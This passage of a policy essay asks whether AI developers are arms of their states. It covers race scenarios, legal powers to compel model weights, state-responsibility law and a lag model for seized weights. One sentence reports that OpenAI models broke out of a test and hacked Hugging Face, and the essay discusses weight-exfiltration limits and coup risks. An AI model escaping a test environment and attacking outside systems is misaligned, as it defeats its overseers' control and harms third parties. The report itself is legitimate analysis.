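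The evidence fits the constrained-private view better for research and product decisions, and the state-directed view better for foreign ownership and for leaving the country, where Manus's founders had almost no room to refuse. A demand for weights would probably fall between the two. Officials can put strong pressure on a founder in Hangzhou, but they are not publicly known to have used it to obtain a model. A founder with 81.6% of the company also has at least some standing to offer them hosted access instead.

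## Should risk models treat AI developers as arms of the state?

Forecasts of an AI race usually have two players, the United States and China, although private companies train nearly all the leading models. These forecasts treat each company as a state proxy, a private body whose conduct counts as that of its home state. Applied to model weights, this assumption means that a government can immediately use whatever its companies have built, for any purpose. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is evidence against the assumption, as is DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips after officials had encouraged it to train on Huawei's. Depending on a model's purpose, though, this simplification may be harmless or a serious error.

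### Who holds the weights in the best-known scenarios

The labs hold the weights for now, and Leopold Aschenbrenner does not think they are arms of the state yet, but he expects them to become so. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a "government AGI project" in 2027 or 2028 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The merged labs might form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies that would be "functionally a project of the national security state".

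In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* rated this forecast open because national security agencies were more involved but no project existed. By December, the president had a task force on superintelligence and officials were testing models before release, but the labs had not merged.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treat states as the main actors in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their warning that China might sabotage an American crash programme is part of a general theory of deterrence, in which attacks start with hacking and could escalate to bombing data centres. They refer to a state's "AI project" but acknowledge that corporations finance the current projects, and they don't claim that governments hold the weights. They think it implausible that a developer could keep weights from a rival superpower, because the attempt would take years and American companies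 would lose many of their foreign researchers. If they are right, a government's legal power over its own developers doesn't give it exclusive access to their weights.

Their theory doesn't need the full proxy assumption. Suppose Beijing threatens to sabotage a training run at Larkfield, the invented American developer. The threat can work if Washington can halt the run, or if Larkfield's managers fear the sabotage themselves. Washington would need the power to stop training, but not a copy of the model. Even that power is incomplete, because the June export order cut off users of two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

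In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, China and the United States treat their AI developers differently. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and within a year the best researchers work for one collective under a fictional lab called DeepCent. The leading American company, OpenBrain, keeps its weights, and the government gains influence through a defence contract. In February 2027 officials consider nationalising OpenBrain, but industry advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China then steals the weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By August officials have a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), but only to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. In October a joint committee of officials and executives starts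 managing the company.

Events have so far differed from the scenario. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA eighteen months before the scenario's officials plan to use it, and the dispute was over contract terms. Anthropic had already delivered its model to the department's systems. In China, share registers from August 2026 show founders still in control of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and there is no public sign of a merged national lab. On public evidence, the scenario has been least accurate about China, where it comes closest to the proxy assumption.

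The AI 2027 scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, found that the lead among the top companies looked more like zero to two months. This makes compulsion less useful, because a government that fails to get access from one company loses little by turning to the next.

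Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that Washington was more likely to gain influence through a growing set of rules, contracts and oversight than by taking ownership. Forethought researchers, comparing a single Western project with several competing ones, treated centralisation as a choice that governments had yet to make. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* is more sceptical of state control, noting that armies depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, yet governments mostly buy these from private suppliers and are often not the largest customer.

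Some arguments for state involvement concern guarding weights rather than using them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) says private development of AI departs from how states handled nuclear weapons and space exploration, and doubts that companies can secure very powerful models alone. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) call lab security a national responsibility, not a private business decision. Guarding the weights would not give a government the right to use the model, but its staff would know where every copy was and who could open it, which would make a later seizure much faster.

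The AI Futures Project changed its account of who would hold model weights in July 2026. Unlike its earlier scenario, *AI 2040* is a recommendation, centred on an agreement between the United States and China. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, technology companies still own the data centres, and auditors from both governments watch what happens inside. The weights are kept in a database that no human can view directly. Data can leave a research site at only about one megabyte a second, and anyone can inspect what leaves. At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, even if nothing else used the connection.

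Plan A was motivated by doubt that governments are in control. In the story told by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US government finds in the late 2020s that "it has no control over the situation" while the race continues. Developers still use the older picture of a race between states when it suits them. In a 2026 post arguing for tighter chip controls, Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028 in which the contest is between America and China.

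### When international law treats a company as the state

International law has its own test for when a private body acts for a state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law. Under Article 5, a state is responsible for what a company does when the company is using "elements of the governmental authority" that the state's law has empowered it to exercise. The Commission's examples include private security firms that work as prison guards. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what private people do "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of", that state.

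The International Court of Justice set a high bar for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped choose their targets. The court still refused to attribute the rebels' abuses to Washington, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

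By this standard, no leading developer is an arm of its state in general, though any of them could become one for a particular act. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody in government is known to have told the company to do it, so Article 8 would not make the United States responsible. The United States would be responsible if an intelligence agency had chosen the target and directed the attack. A state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting someone else's act. The court held in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

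The result would be much the same for Chinese labs. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's, so a fund's 0.28% stake in DeepSeek certainly does not. A general duty to help the intelligence services does not make a lab's ordinary work an act of the Chinese state either. But if an agency used that duty to make Beihe, the invented Hangzhou lab, hack a foreign network, Beihe would be acting on the state's instructions, and China would be responsible for the hack.

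A state that holds the weights can use the model itself, without acting through the developer. If American officials copied Larkfield's model and attacked another country with it, the United States would be responsible because its own staff had acted. A state can also be responsible for its own failures when a private party causes the harm. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them.

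Lawyers therefore ask who directed a particular past act, while people who model AI risk ask what a government could do with a company's model in the future. A lab that has never legally counted as an arm of the state can still hand over everything the first time an official asks, so a finding of legal independence is poor evidence about access. It can also be a mistake to infer broad access from state direction, since a government that directs one project at a lab may have no power over the rest of the lab's work.

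### The powers compared

The table below applies the six questions to the main powers in the United States, Europe and China. It omits party committees and state shareholdings because they work without an order that a company could refuse.

| Power | What it reaches | Trigger | Who authorises | Secret? | Refusal or appeal | Cost of refusal; pay | Used on a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
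| US supply contract | Use on agreed terms | A purchase | The department | Sometimes | Free to refuse | Lost business; a fee | Yes |
| DPA rated order | Priority service; control of terms disputed | National defence need | President or delegated agency | No | Narrow grounds; can sue | $10,000 fine, a year in prison; normal price | Threatened in February 2026 |
| US plant seizure statutes | Possession of a plant | A refused order; one statute also needs war or imminent war | President | No | Can sue | Three years in prison; fair rental under one statute | No |
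| US emergency economic powers | Property in which a foreigner has an interest | Declared emergency, mainly foreign | President | Not usually | Can sue | Fine or prison; possible takings claim | No |
| Is-informed letter | Nothing; blocks exports | Risk of misuse abroad | Commerce Secretary | Recipient may disclose it | Little court review | $1 million fine, 20 years in prison; no pay | Yes, June 2026 |
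| US pre-release testing | Early access for tests | A new leading model | Federal agencies | Terms unpublished | Voluntary in law | Risk of a block; no known fee | Yes |
| National security letter | Listed customer records | Terrorism or spying inquiry | Head of an FBI field office | Usually | Court can cancel it | Five years in prison for breaking the gag to obstruct | Cannot reach weights |
| FISA directive | A foreign target's communications | Foreign intelligence need | Attorney General and intelligence director | Yes | Secret court | Contempt and fines; prevailing rate | No known use on weights |
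| US warrant or subpoena | Evidence, possibly weights | Suspected crime, or relevance to an inquiry | Judge, or prosecutors for a subpoena | Sometimes | Often only after a search or contempt | Contempt; no fee for the model | No known use on weights |
| UK capability notice | Continued ability to read data | Necessity and proportionality | Home Secretary and a senior judge | Yes | Review and tribunal | Injunction; part of the costs | No, but used on Apple |
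| EU AI Act | Documents, then the model, possibly its weights | Inadequate documents or systemic risk | European Commission | No | EU court, but the order stands meanwhile | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; no pay | Information requests only |
| Dutch supply law | Veto over company decisions | Threat to supplies | Minister | At first | Court, but must obey meanwhile | Minister can reverse decisions | No, used on a chipmaker |
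| Chinese intelligence and data laws | Help, data and files | Intelligence or security task | Agency, or city-level security chief | Yes | Few remedies | Fines or detention; some compensation | None known |
| Chinese mobilisation law | Priority for military producers, including software | Threat to sovereignty, security or development | Legislature's standing committee and president | Hard to hide | No suit over acts of state | Compensation for direct losses | No |
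| Chinese investment order | Reversal of a sale | Foreign purchase of important technology | State planning agency | Public, without reasons | Final | Exit bans on founders; no pay | Manus, which had no frontier model |

Governments have used contracts, early testing and an export ban on frontier models, all of which are quick to arrange. There is no public case of a government forcing a developer to deliver its weights. The EU and Chinese laws, which most clearly cover files, are not known to have been used this way. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that governments haven't used their secret powers to obtain weights. An analyst estimating the probability that compulsion would succeed therefore has no public track record to start from.

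### What a late copy is worth

A simple calculation can still show how much the proxy assumption matters. Suppose a government demands the best model of a developer in its own country. Let *p* be the chance that it eventually gets a working copy, and *d* the delay in months. Let *o* be the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the developer's. The developer keeps improving while the government waits, so the copy is *d* months old when it arrives. If open models have caught up by then, the government can simply download one. Its expected lag behind the developer is

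*p* × min(*d*, *o*) + (1 − *p*) × *o*.

Under assumptions generous to the government, compulsion has a probability *p* = 0.8 of succeeding, success takes *d* = 3 months, and an equally good model becomes available to download after *o* = 7 months. The expected lag is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8 months, which is 3.2 months shorter than the lag without compulsion. Whenever *d* is smaller than *o*, the saving is *p* × (*o* − *d*). If compulsion takes nine months, it saves nothing, because the government could have downloaded an equally good model two months earlier. The proxy assumption amounts to setting *p* to 1 and *d* to 0, which makes the lag zero.

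Estimates of *o* vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap was also about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI put the average gap across many abilities from January to May at only four months, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

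Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also depend on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. In June, the gap was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on one index and matched GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could yet measure how long open models would take to reach that score. Such figures therefore understate the distance to the best closed model.

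With *p* held at 0.8, the expected lag in months comes out as follows:

| Open models trail by | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 months | 2.8 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

Earlier disputes give a rough idea of the delay. Lavabit held out for 40 days before giving up its keys. Yahoo began complying about six months after the government took it to court, and at that pace compulsion would save 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 0.8 months. The European Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, and more than three months later it was still assessing the replies and had not ordered access to any model. But Truman took control of the steel mills overnight, so a government willing to act first and argue in court afterwards could make the delay very short.

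The copy also becomes more outdated after it arrives. In the example with a three-month delay, open models catch up with it four months after it arrives, and its lead over that time averages two months. jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the frontier within a quarter and behind what capable hobbyists can run at home within a year. The second estimate has some support, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

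A government gains more from compelling access when a developer's best internal model is further ahead of its best public one, provided the government knows that the internal model exists. If Larkfield's internal model is five months ahead, open models trail it by 7 + 5 = 12 months. A government that gets the internal model after three months has an expected lag of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 months, so compulsion saves 7.2 months instead of 3.2. If it gets only the released model, its expected lag is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8 months.

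A willing competitor has the opposite effect. If another American company is two months behind Larkfield and ready to sign a contract, the government can fall back on that company's model, and *o* is effectively 2. A seizure that takes three months then saves no time. This is close to the Pentagon's position in February, when other vendors had accepted the terms that Anthropic rejected.

The formula also omits the developer's reaction. A setback like the one Anthropic reportedly suffered from the autumn pause in cryptography research can delay every later model, while a seized copy loses its advantage within months. The fallback could fail as well. Much of it consists of Chinese models, and Beijing discussed limiting foreign downloads in 2026, though it later proposed milder rules.

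### Whether coercion loses the frontier

jhallard's thought experiment traces how a coerced lab would fall behind. The lab trains a version of its model without refusals, but takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave. Their teams need reorganising, investors worry that the government could requisition the company's technology, and a loss of funding forces a bailout in exchange for board seats. Officials also can't seize the lab's tacit knowledge, the part of its know-how that nobody has written down.

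Staff have sometimes influenced whether a company works with the military. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. This suggests that staff resistance can fade, or that companies can stop yielding to it.

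The events of 2026 fit the theory less well. The government called Anthropic a security risk in March and cut off its best models in June, but in autumn the company was still at the frontier and pitching its shares to investors. These events only partly test the theory, which is mainly about what happens after a lab is forced to retrain its model, because nobody forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. They do suggest that a lab can survive considerable official hostility. Staff may even rally behind an employer that refuses.

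A more basic problem is the assumption that no frontier lab is willing to work with the state. jhallard states this assumption and adds that if one were willing, "the game collapses". Yet OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February, and Anthropic itself had willingly built Claude Gov. Lab staff are not uniformly hostile to the state either. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They were asking for more government power over their own industry, though many of them might still refuse to work on surveillance.

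Tacit knowledge may also be easier to extract than jhallard suggests. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* very roughly estimates that about 47% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if researchers could come and go from a guarded site whose reports officials redacted, and about 14% if they had to stay inside and could not communicate. The reasoning is that people can memorise many improvements, but large datasets are harder to carry out. If that is right, a state could learn a lot by questioning a few researchers, though they would have to talk and the state would need someone able to use what they said.

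How much leverage researchers gain from being able to leave depends on where the lab is. Researchers in California can change employers at will, and jhallard expects some to leave the country if pressed hard enough. China can bar its citizens from leaving, as it did with the founders of Manus. An exit ban removes only part of researchers' leverage, because it doesn't make them do productive work.

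The opposing view is that a determined state will always prevail. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would of course step in if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow. jhallard agrees and disputes only the price. Past cases support this view for things that already exist, such as Lavabit's encryption keys, but much less for things a company would have to make. The Justice Department dropped its attempt to make Apple write new software, and the Pentagon never issued the DPA order that might have forced Anthropic to change Claude.

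A state's leverage over an AI lab will probably grow as research is automated. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. Governments have long experience of managing executives through board seats, personal liability and pressure on contracts, so a patient government could wait for automation to weaken the staff's position. *AI 2027* partly fits this pattern. When new clearance rules push out some of OpenBrain's employees in spring 2027, the loss hurts the company only somewhat because AI does so much of the work. By October most employees can no longer contribute usefully to the research, so their leverage would have to be political, yet the White House abandons its plan to replace the chief executive after they protest.

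### Arms races, misuse, treaties and power grabs

Treating a developer as an arm of its state is most defensible for a rival state planning years ahead. A Chinese general cannot count on Larkfield's contract terms holding in a war, and would be foolish to plan on the company refusing access. Over five years, a four-month error in estimating when the Pentagon gets a model hardly matters. But in a close race, the same error can change which state is ahead. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in autumn 2027. If the American government were 3.8 months behind OpenBrain while Beijing could use DeepCent's model immediately, the Chinese state would have the better model.

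The assumption also treats competing companies as one team. American labs withhold their methods from each other and hire away each other's staff, so an estimate that pools their chips and researchers exaggerates what Washington could direct at short notice. In *AI 2027*, a plan to move data centres to OpenBrain would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, so much depends on whether the government can carry out such a transfer.

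For misuse by terrorists or criminals, the developer's safeguards, the security of its weights and its decision whether to publish them matter much more than the home state's access. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree that nobody should release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. To keep that agreement, a government would need the power to stop an upload, including one by an employee who believes that everyone should have the technology. A government that assumed it already controlled its labs when it signed might never create that power.

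The same gap affects larger treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for an agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades, and stages for building up to that agreement. Governments would sign it, but companies would have to stop their training runs. If Larkfield ignored the treaty, the United States could be in breach for failing to prevent it, even though Larkfield was not its proxy. Foreign inspectors would also face American export controls and China's rules on giving data to foreign authorities. A model of treaty compliance should therefore represent whether each government can see what its labs are doing and stop them, separately from whether it can use their AI models.

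Treating AI developers as arms of the state is most misleading in the study of power grabs, because it leaves out the conflict under study. Aschenbrenner worries that the head of a private lab could have "the power to literally coup the US government", which makes sense only if the lab is not an arm of the government. The Forethought researchers worry about the small group that would run a merged project. A president might also use a model against courts, opponents or voters, and a developer that refused to help with mass surveillance would then be a check on the president. That check is weak if other developers agree to help, and it weakens further as automation reduces the number of people whose refusal counts. To study it, an analyst needs to treat the president, Congress, the company's leaders and its staff as separate actors. The legal process also matters, because a developer's refusal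 may protect nobody if the president can compel access alone and in secret. Requiring a judge's approval or notice to Congress would give someone else the chance to object before officials have the weights.
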